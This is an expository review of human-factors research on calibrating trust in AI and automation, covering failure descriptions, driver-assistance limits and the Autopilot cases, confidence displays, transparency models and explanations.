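This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience, because the measure of calibration depends on the AI's performance as well as on people's trust. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70% whatever they see. If the AI is right 55% of the time in one set of cases and 75% in another, people who see the first set will be off by 15 points and people who see the second by only 5. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though it had no effect on anyone's trust.

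The gap appears smaller in the trust ratings themselves. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in these ratings, and adding the introductions explained another 5.4%. Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since they had no feedback.

The limitation wasn't very useful to know about. Participants couldn't tell which of their 15 images would have produced a different result if rotated slightly, so they had little reason to trust one prediction less than another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a general warning that the system is fragile than about the effect of telling users where it fails.

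### Describing where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested more specific information. Their 225 participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI and were told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one difficult group and 20% of another. Some participants with the AI also saw a note about its poor accuracy whenever a case belonged to a difficult group.

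People who had the AI and these notes did significantly better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. Overall, they didn't do significantly better than people who had the AI without the notes. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The notes helped most clearly when people had to tell apart two kinds of woodpecker, which the AI got right only 20% of the time. People who used the AI without notes did worse than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. People with the notes avoided this because they could already tell the birds apart and only needed to know when to ignore the AI.

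The notes didn't significantly improve accuracy on the difficult reviews. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since every review was either genuine or fake, participants could have been right about four in five of these by reversing the AI's answer. Most people probably didn't think of this, and they weren't good enough at spotting fake reviews for their own judgment to help much. A note that told them to reverse the answer might have worked better.

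Mozannar and colleagues instead trained people before they started using the AI. Their algorithm looks for groups of cases in which people tend to wrongly rely on the AI or wrongly ignore it. A language model then describes each group, and users practise on examples. In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos, with about 50 people in each condition.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
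|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Training improved accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, enough for people working with the AI to do better than either did alone. It made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The AI was much better than people at those, so there was less to gain from knowing when to overrule it. Mozannar and colleagues add that the AI's explanations often showed when it was uncertain.

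Everyone in both experiments saw a card about the AI, so these results show only the effect of adding training to a card. A simpler form of training, based on groups found by another algorithm, raised accuracy on the traffic lights to 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right groups to describe.

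Training doesn't always change how much people trust a system. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people who took a tutorial on fake reviews said it was useful, but guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy didn't significantly raise their trust in its predictions.

### Why specific descriptions may work better than warnings

Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a design guide, recommends telling users about a system's limitations so that they don't trust it too much. A general warning that a system can make mistakes may achieve this, but it gives users no reason to be more careful with one case than another.

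Suppose a warning prompts the bookkeeper to check a random 10% of her invoices. She will find about 10% of the program's errors. If she instead learns that the program fails on half of unusual invoices, she can check only those. They make up 5% of her invoices but contain 72% of the errors, so she finds about seven times as many errors with half as much checking.

This works only if she can recognise an unusual invoice when she sees one and can read it better than the program can. The woodpecker notes met both conditions. The reviews were easy to recognise but hard to judge. The skin-lesion participants could make little use of what they learned because they couldn't identify the images on which the AI was most fragile.

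Descriptions also need to be short enough to remember. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting them to failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings they see all the time. A description of a language model with thousands of narrow weaknesses would therefore have to leave out most of those weaknesses.

If a description leaves out some failures, people may assume the system works well in those cases. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who saw notes on difficult cases tended to rely on the AI more in the other cases. This was reasonable in the experiment, where the AI was right on 95% of those other cases. With a real system, nobody may have tested some of them. A list of known failures could then lead people to trust the system too much in the untested cases, unless it also includes the cases that developers haven't tested.

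Timing may also matter. Cabrera and colleagues showed participants each note alongside the case it applied to, while Mozannar and colleagues tested people soon after training. A driver who reads about her car's limits in the manual may need to remember them months later. Developers could write descriptions in advance and display them when a relevant case comes up, if the system can recognise the case. A live confidence signal could help with failures nobody has described, but only if the system can detect that something is wrong.

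## What has driver assistance shown about misjudged limits?

Carmakers list the limits of their driver-assistance systems in the owner's manual, and people have died when drivers relied on a system beyond those limits. Driver assistance is therefore a good case for studying whether written limits prevent overreliance. The industry also has an unusually clear way of defining those limits.

### Where a system is designed to drive

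A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for, which can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues simulated a typical domain: a four-lane divided highway in good to moderate weather, with the car going at least 40 miles per hour when the driver switches the system on.

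This domain is usually smaller than the operating envelope, because people can also use a system outside it. Reliability can vary within the domain too. One of Manser and colleagues' simulated cars drove too close to motorcycles and wandered in its lane where dirt hid the markings, even on the kind of road it was meant for.

The standards body SAE International sorts driving systems into levels. Three of them matter most here.

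| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise all the time |
| 3 | Drives within its domain | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives within its domain and reaches a safe state by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is driving |

The safety of a Level 2 system such as Tesla's Autopilot depends on the driver noticing when the system can't handle a situation, whereas the safety of a Level 4 system such as Waymo's driverless taxis depends on the company having correctly defined the conditions the system can handle.

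### What drivers learn from a description

Many experiments use adaptive cruise control, which is simpler than any of these. It keeps a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead, while the driver steers. Its braking force is limited, and its sensors sometimes miss a vehicle. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes many drivers as having a rudimentary understanding of these limits and trusting the system too much.

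In an experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same cruise control. One was correct, one left out the problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes the experiment.

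Trust rose steadily among drivers with the correct description, even though they ran into the system's limits. It also rose among those with the extra warnings, though from a lower starting point. Trust fell steadily among drivers with the idealised description and didn't recover, so hiding the problems raised trust only at the start.

The researchers also gave drivers a visual side task, on the theory that people who expect trouble will look away from the road less. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a difficult situation arose. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after experiencing the problem once, and on a real road that first experience could be a crash.

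The drivers with extra warnings soon stopped expecting problems that never came, and by the second drive they were paying less attention in those situations. This was reasonable, because the warnings were false. But the same thing happened with accurate warnings in a second study on real roads. Fifteen people who were new to adaptive cruise control read the manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust levelled off after about 185 km, and they tended to gradually forget limits they had read about but not encountered.

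Ten drives are too few to justify forgetting a limit. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of the limits from time to time on the car's display. It also concludes that more information is better in the long run, which goes further than the evidence. False warnings did little lasting harm to trust, but the experiment didn't test whether a long list of warnings makes people forget the ones that matter.

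Information given in advance may also stop people from overreacting to a single event. In a simulator experiment with 47 people, a car driving itself on the motorway malfunctioned for some of them and pulled over safely. Trust among those who knew little about malfunctions fell from 5.60 to 5.13 out of 7, then rose to 5.55. Trust barely changed among those who had learned what causes malfunctions and had experienced one in practice, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83. Learning about malfunctions hadn't noticeably lowered their trust beforehand either.

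These two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each dip separately instead of comparing the dips, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. Steady trust also isn't necessarily correct, and the experiment didn't compare people's ratings with how often the car would malfunction.

### Trusting a car that fails four times in five

Knowing a system's limits can even make people trust it more. *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) put people in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car with an emergency stop button. Each full run included five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping in front of the car. The car could handle one of the five in one version and four in the other.

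Participants earned a point for every second in automated mode and 200 points for stopping the car before a hazard it couldn't handle. They lost 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the run. Of the 48 people who finished, 33 rode in the same version twice. Before the second run, a researcher explained the car's limits and the reasons for them, for example that a cheap camera works poorly in fog.

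| | Less capable car, before | Less capable car, after | More capable car, before | More capable car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32% | 65% | 54% | 71% |
| Crashes per run | 1.00 | 0.38 | About 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Unnecessary stops per run | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |

The changes in crashes and stops were statistically significant only for the less capable car.

After the explanation, people trusted a car that failed at four out of five hazards almost as much as a car that failed at only one. The gap in trust between the two cars shrank from 22 points to five, although the change was just short of statistically significant. Someone who judges calibration by whether people trust better systems more would say the explanation made it worse.

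The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Khastgir and colleagues asked whether participants trusted the system to do what it was supposed to do "as advertised". If a car fails in the way its makers described, it still meets that standard fairly well. Participants may have been rating how predictable the car was, which would fit with the finding that they trusted it more and had fewer crashes.

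Khastgir and colleagues count an unnecessary stop as a sign of distrust, and conclude that a very limited system with a lot of explanation isn't a good solution. But the scoring rewarded caution. Assuming the car crashes if the driver doesn't stop for a hazard it can't handle, stopping gives a better expected score whenever the chance of such a hazard is above about 2%. Everyone in the less capable car also crashed on the first run, which cut the run short and left less time for unnecessary stops.

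Some of the fall in crashes may have come from practice, because people always got the explanation before their second run, when they had already ridden the route once. The 15 people in the control group got no explanation, and their trust didn't change much between runs. But they switched from one version of the car to the other, and Khastgir and colleagues don't report their crashes, so we can't tell how much practice helped.

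### Making a limit visible

Drivers can know a limit and still not recognise when they have reached it. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006), the cruise control could brake at no more than 0.28 g, or 28% of the acceleration due to gravity. The researchers told all 24 drivers this figure, but few drivers can convert such a figure into a stopping distance while watching the brake lights ahead. From 55 miles per hour, a car braking at 0.28 g needs about 110 metres to stop, while one braking at 0.9 g needs about 34.

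Half of the experiment's conditions therefore included a display that showed drivers the limit. A yellow shape moved down the screen as the car got closer to the one in front, and grew as the gap closed faster. Dashed lines marked where the cruise control would run out of braking power. The display was always on, so drivers could learn how the shape behaved in ordinary traffic.

Seppelt and Lee tested the display in two situations. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the cruise control to keep its distance. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often than those without it, and had no collisions, while the other group had five. The earlier braking is better evidence that the display helped than the collision counts are, because if each collision was equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group about one time in 16.

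In heavy rain, the radar sometimes lost the car ahead, and the cruise control sped up. A shape on the display faded as the rain got heavier and froze when the radar failed. The display did not significantly change how drivers responded. Many had already switched the cruise control off in the rain, so they met few failures and the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit. Drivers can also see rain for themselves, unlike a braking limit.

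Manser and colleagues tried a simpler signal on simulated Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Half of their 48 drivers had an icon that showed only whether the system was on. For the other half, the icon also flashed yellow and beeped at things like faded lane markings. The main results in their summary compare the two systems rather than the two displays. Drivers understood the Level 4 system better and trusted it more by the second drive. One reason may be that the Level 4 system handled everything it met, so drivers who assumed it would were right, whereas drivers using the Level 3 system had to learn where it would fail.

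### What happened with Autopilot

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in 2017 that the car had let him use Autopilot on a kind of road that Tesla hadn't designed it for. The board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they are designed for. A written limit on where to use the system protects drivers only if they remember and follow it, but a car can check its location before letting them switch the system on.

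The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed a much larger investigation in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In all, the regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to have played a part.

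The regulator described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It also found that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more alerts, and the regulator then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

These figures don't account for how far people drove with and without Autopilot, so they don't show that using it is more dangerous. Nor do they show that every inattentive driver misunderstood what the system could do. Some may have known they should watch the road and looked at their phones anyway, especially after months without trouble. Better information about the limits would do little for those drivers, but a car that checks where they are looking might help.

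### What's in a name?

Drivers also infer what a system can do from its name. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver-assistance systems. When asked about the name "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system, compared with no more than about a third for each of the other names.

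An experiment by the motoring organisation AAA went further by letting people drive the car. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that half of the participants heard their system called "AutonoDrive", and their training stressed what it could do. The others learned about "DriveAssist", with more emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

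People who gave that answer had at least noticed the exaggeration. More worryingly, the AutonoDrive group was more likely to wrongly believe that the car could drive itself. Both the name and the training differed between the groups, so the experiment can't show how much of this came from the name. Real buyers, though, tend to get both together from the same company.

US courts and regulators have since considered how Tesla described its systems. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had Autopilot on and was looking for a phone he had dropped. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the trial judge upheld the verdict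 in February 2026.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state, but avoided it in February 2026, when the department said the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

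Although Tesla told drivers in its manuals to stay attentive throughout, the jury gave the company a third of the blame and the state found its marketing misleading. Neither the jury nor the state measured what drivers believed, but both decisions are consistent with the experiments, in which people were unprepared for a system's problems when its description played them down.

### When nobody has to supervise

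Waymo's passengers only have to decide whether to get in, and don't need to know where its cars might fail. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is a good record, but it is an average, and like the bookkeeper's success rate it can hide a condition the system handles badly. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, in which case a count of injury crashes wouldn't include these incidents.

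A passenger who had taken a hundred safe rides had no reason to expect this and no way to do anything about it. She didn't have to, because the state and the company took the cars off freeways while the taxis kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. This applied functional specificity to a whole fleet at once, whereas the drivers of two million Teslas would have had to make the same adjustment one by one.

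### Why chatbots are different

This kind of adjustment requires someone to define the system's domain in terms a machine can check. A car can compare its position with a map and its speed with a limit. Nobody has defined such a domain for a general-purpose language model. People use the same chatbot for poems, contracts and medical questions, and its failures don't follow those categories. It can answer three versions of a question correctly and get the fourth wrong, so a rule like "highways only" has no obvious equivalent.

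Drivers also get better feedback than chatbot users do. A car that drifts out of its lane is visibly going wrong, so drivers given the idealised description learned about a limit as soon as they met it, and their trust fell. A chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, so a user may never notice the error and could go on trusting the model just as much for years.

The findings about people probably carry over to language models better than the engineering does. There is no obvious reason users of language models would remember limits they never run into better than drivers do, or be less swayed by an ambitious name. A company can also build a narrower product on a language model and define its domain. The maker of the bookkeeper's program could have it reject anything that isn't an invoice, much as a car can refuse to switch on its system away from a highway. The program would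 still handle handwritten bills poorly, even though they are inside its domain.

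## Can live signals warn users that a system is near its limits?

A system can handle some cases badly even inside its domain. A fixed rule about where to use the system won't catch those cases, but a live signal might. It gives users information when they have to decide whether to rely on the system, as the cruise-control display did when it showed drivers that braking power was running out. Designers have tried such signals in cockpits, on robots and in software that advises people on decisions. Some signals show a single confidence score, while others continuously report what the system is doing and why.

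### Pilots and ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows the wrong advice can make things worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network-based aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

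Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The display let pilots rely on the aid more on some approaches than on others, whereas an overall reliability figure gives them the same reason to follow it on every approach. The pilots were also well placed to use the display, because an instructor who doubts the aid can watch how the aircraft responds and fall back on training. Many users of AI systems have no comparable alternative when they doubt the system.

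### Better-calibrated trust, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that a confidence signal can help people match their trust to a model's reliability without improving their decisions. They showed 72 people eight facts, such as age and occupation, about each of a series of adults from 1994 census data. Participants predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers used equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence, from barely above 50% to nearly 100%.

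When participants didn't see the model's confidence score, they chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level, so they apparently couldn't tell which predictions were doubtful. When they saw the score, they chose the model's answer more often if its confidence was above 80%. This held even for participants who had to choose before seeing the model's prediction. Instead of a score, nine other people saw which facts had influenced each prediction, and their choices showed no such pattern.

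Yet the final answers were no more accurate with the score than without it. The model alone was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%.

Some simple algebra explains how this can happen. At a given level of model confidence, let h be the share of cases the person gets right and m the share the model gets right. Cases that both get right count towards both shares, so

(share only the person gets right) − (share only the model gets right) = h − m.

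When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right. Overruling the model in every disagreement at a given level therefore improves accuracy only if h, the participants' accuracy at that level, is greater than m, the model's. In the experiment, m was greater at all five levels. The score correctly showed participants when the model was more likely to be wrong, but they were also more likely to be wrong on those cases.

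The result would be different for someone who made mistakes on different cases. In this invented example, both people are right 65% of the time overall and the model is right 75% of the time, as in the experiment.

| | Model unsure (half the cases) | Model sure (the other half) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Person who finds the same cases hard | 52% | 78% | 65% |
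| Person equally good at both | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| First person, making best use of the score | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Second person, making best use of the score | 65% | 95% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants this kind of advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from the model. But the model's accuracy on ordinary cases fell only from 84% to 83%, so knowing this fact probably gave participants little to add. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, since it compared 36 people who saw the score with 36 who didn't.

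So a live signal needs to be accurate, and users need something useful to turn to when it drops, such as their own judgment, a colleague, or a slower and more careful method.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

A low score gives users no hint of what is wrong. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed that systems should show more. "Situation awareness" is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Their model has three levels, which a display for a scouting robot might fill in like this:

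- Level 1, what the system is doing and planning: the robot is taking the eastern road.
- Level 2, why: the map shows that the bridge on the shorter route is closed.
- Level 3, what it expects and how uncertainly: the robot should arrive in 12 minutes, with a 30% chance of getting stuck in mud.

Level 3 warns of a limit directly. Level 2 can do so indirectly, because an operator who knows that the bridge reopened this morning can see that the plan depends on an old map, which a confidence score computed from that map would not reveal.

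Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, report that operators in several simulations performed better as systems became more transparent, and also saw transparent systems as more trustworthy. Higher trust is evidence of better calibration only if the operators trusted the systems too little to begin with. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a 2018 review by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues from the same group, concludes that the model helps people calibrate their trust.

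Evidence from outside the group is more mixed. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found only 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. But other reviews link transparency to more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or a heavier workload. The average effect may not be very informative, since a display that helps with one task could easily distract from another.

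*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested one such display on 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Automation could take over some of the tasks when the aviators' estimated workload got too high. In half the sessions, a panel showed this estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested taking over or just took over.

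The panel made no statistically significant difference to aviators' trust in the automation (p = 0.098), but letting them decide about takeovers raised it (p = 0.002). The first result is unsurprising because the panel showed why the automation was stepping in, not how well it would do the task, which gave aviators little reason to trust the automation more or less.

The second result doesn't show better calibration either. The automation was designed to score about 80% on most tasks in every session, so its capability never changed. The researchers treated looking less at an automated task as a sign of trust, but a task that the automation does at 80% may well be worth looking at.

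Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such panels during demanding flying because they conclude that the panel raised workload and made events harder to anticipate. But the averages in their report seem to contradict this. On questions about what would happen next, aviators scored 0.72 and 0.54 out of 1 in the two conditions with the panel, compared with 0.21 and 0.36 without it. They also multitasked more efficiently with the panel, but did worse on questions that tested their understanding of the situation, such as which tasks the automation had recently taken over. Unless someone mislabelled the averages, the recommendation looks premature.

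### Robots that rate their own competence

Some researchers want a robot to judge whether it is fit for a task, both before and during the work. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines machine self-confidence as a system's estimate of its ability to achieve its goals, taking into account uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and actions.

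In the researchers' example, an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy through a road network while avoiding a pursuer. Roadside sensors detect the pursuer only occasionally and sometimes raise false alarms. A human supervisor, who doesn't know in detail how the vehicle works, can tell it to be bolder or more cautious. The vehicle could report its self-confidence on a scale from −1 (none) to +1 (complete), but a score of −0.5 wouldn't help the supervisor decide what to change. The researchers therefore split self-confidence into five factors.

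| Factor | What could lower it for the convoy |
|---|---|
| Match with the user's intent | The supervisor cares most about safety, but the vehicle's goals favour speed |
| Quality of the model and data | The real pursuer is faster than the one in the vehicle's model |
| Quality of the solver | The planning software copes badly with a network this large |
| Expected outcome | Even a good plan leaves a high risk of capture |
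| Past experience | The vehicle has done badly on similar missions |

A supervisor might respond to a poor expected outcome by choosing another route or calling off the mission, but would only need to correct a mistaken goal.

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) show how to compute two of the factors. To compute the expected outcome, the system simulates the mission many times and compares the results with a standard that someone has set. If the standard is to escape within 20 minutes and 900 of 1,000 simulated runs meet it, this factor will be high. To compute solver quality, a separate statistical model predicts how well the planning software will do on the current problem. The researchers checked both measures in numerical simulations. They cite separate experiments with people as evidence that the approach helps, but it is much harder to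 show that a supervisor will use a score well than that the score behaves sensibly in a simulation.

The system also computes both factors largely on the assumption that its model of the world is correct. Suppose the pursuer is twice as fast as the model assumes. The planner may find an excellent plan for evading the slower pursuer, and 900 of 1,000 simulated convoys may escape, but the real convoy may still be caught. The model quality factor should detect this error, but it is one of the three factors that Israelsen and colleagues leave for future work.

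### Confidence outside the familiar range

Almost every live signal has the same problem. A confidence score, for example, is based on the system's data and assumptions, so it may be least reliable where those no longer apply, which is also where users most need a warning.

A classifier's confidence can even rise as cases become less like the data used to build it. A common type of classifier gives each case a number x and converts it into a probability of "yes" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If x runs from −3 to 3 in the data used to build it, its confidence in "yes" never exceeds about 95% on that data. But if an input unlike any of that data gets an x of 10, the formula gives 99.995%. The probability is higher because the input is further from the dividing line between "yes" and "no", even though none of the data was that far from the line.

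The bookkeeper's program could make this kind of mistake with an Arabic invoice. In the numerals used in much of the Arab world, five is a small loop that looks like a Western zero. A program built to recognise only Western digits has to divide its probability among those ten, and may well give nearly all of it to zero. The bookkeeper would then see a wrong amount with a high confidence score. This problem did not arise in the census experiment because the test cases came from the same data set as the cases used to build the model.

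In another experiment on icing, Sarter and others found that accurate information from a decision aid helped pilots handle ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did with no information from the aid. The harm was especially large when the icing was unfamiliar and when the aid issued commands instead of describing the situation. Pilots who are told only what to do may find it harder to notice that the advice doesn't fit the situation.

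Users' learning could add to the problem. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models reliance as a product of memory. In the study's task, people searching aerial images could get an instant hint from automation that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a perfectly reliable one from a human commander. A display gave clues to the automation's reliability, such as the age of its data. In the model, a person stores each experience as a set of clues, a choice and an outcome, and predicts the next outcome from similar experiences, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. The model's predictions resembled people's ratings of the automation.

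If people learn this way, someone who has seen high confidence followed by success a hundred times will expect success the first time the system is out of its range, because she has no reason yet to think the signal's meaning has changed. Lebiere and colleagues worry that an attacker could exploit this by damaging a system's performance without changing what its display shows. Ordinary changes in conditions could have the same effect by accident.

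One response is to add a second signal, called out-of-range detection, which compares each new input with the data used to build the system and flags those that differ by more than a set threshold. The bookkeeper, for example, could see a note that an invoice looks unlike those the program learned from, even if the program's confidence is 99%.

Setting the threshold is hard. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of even a good detector's warnings can be false, and the bookkeeper may learn to ignore them, as operators do with the alarms Parasuraman and Riley described.

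An unfamiliar input isn't always difficult, either. The program might read an invoice on bright pink paper correctly but misread a handwritten 7 of a kind common in its training data. Such a detector would probably also miss many language model failures, because these models often get one of several very similar questions wrong. The skin-lesion system in Ventura and colleagues' experiment displayed a score for how closely each image matched its training data, but every participant saw the score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

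Developers can test how a signal behaves in unusual conditions before anyone depends on it. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) recommend checking robots' confidence estimates against their observed accuracy, and running trials with noise, blocked views and situations outside the training data. They also propose that a robot should make a pessimistic estimate of how safe an action will be. At a 5% level, the action should turn out less safe than estimated in no more than 5% of test trials. When no action looks safe enough, the robot should switch to a fallback, such as stopping. The user then doesn't have to interpret a score, but the 5% applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

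### Stepping in when trust looks wrong

A signal that is always on competes with the task for the user's attention. Some systems instead try to detect when a user trusts them too much or too little, and intervene only then. Okamura and Yamada argue in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that researchers have studied continuous transparency much more than ways of finding and correcting poor calibration. They propose detecting poor calibration from the user's behaviour. Suppose a user would get a task right 80% of the time and the system currently gets it right 60% of the time. If she keeps handing the task to the system, she probably overtrusts it, and a cue might make her reconsider. In an experiment they published in 2020, people who got cues ended up better calibrated than people who got none, whichever kind of cue they saw.

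This approach needs a good estimate of the system's current success rate, so it has the same problem outside the familiar range. It also has to distinguish overtrust from other reasons for relying on a system, such as being busy.

It can be hard to make live warnings work. The one in CRiDiT, a chatbot built by Ding and colleagues, had no visible effect on the system's estimates of users' trust. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. When its estimate of a user's trust was well above its estimate of its own trustworthiness, it displayed a warning to check the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. The trust estimate didn't change on 21 of the 26 overtrust steps where this warning appeared alone. It also stayed the same on 19 of the 29 steps where the two estimates roughly matched and, by design, no warning appeared.

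This is only weak evidence that such warnings are useless. The researchers did not assign interventions at random, and a hidden observer set the score for the system's trustworthiness by hand. About 85% of the weight in the trust estimate came from whether users accepted the chatbot's answers, so someone who took the warning seriously, checked the answer, found it correct and accepted it would hardly have registered as more careful. The thresholds were also so low that the estimates met the criteria for some intervention on 103 of the 144 steps, and people soon stop paying attention to a warning that appears most of the time.

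Trust changed more when the system also changed the chatbot's answer, for example by adding an explanation or correcting an error. Trust changed on 19 of 21 such steps, but it rose on 14 of them, which is the wrong direction for someone who already trusts the system too much. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the system made them, but by improving the answer, and with it the system's score, rather than by making users more cautious. Trust rose on three of those six steps.

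## Do explanations calibrate trust or only raise it?

Besides showing its confidence, a system can explain how it reached each output, and many researchers hope this will help users spot the bad ones. Suppose the bookkeeper's program highlights the part of an invoice where it found the amount due. If it highlights the supplier's phone number, she can see that the amount is wrong, even if she doesn't know how accurate the program usually is on such invoices.

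The argument for explanations has three steps:

1. An explanation reveals the process by which the system reached its output.
2. Users can judge whether that process suits the case in front of them.
3. They will therefore reject bad outputs and accept good ones.

The last step also assumes that users will make the effort to judge. If any step fails, an explanation may still raise trust without improving calibration. This is why the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation.

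### Learning why a system makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased students' trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

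The explanation corrected undertrust when the aid was reliable but did harm when it was unreliable. Knowing why mistakes happen may make each one seem less alarming, but it helps users choose when to rely on the aid only if they can recognise the cases it will get wrong. In Khastgir and colleagues' study, passengers also trusted a bad self-driving car more after learning why it failed, but they had learned which hazards to watch for, and they crashed less.

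### Seeing inside the model

The most direct way to reveal a system's process is to show people the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model added up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, its predictions were the same for everyone.

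The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's price.

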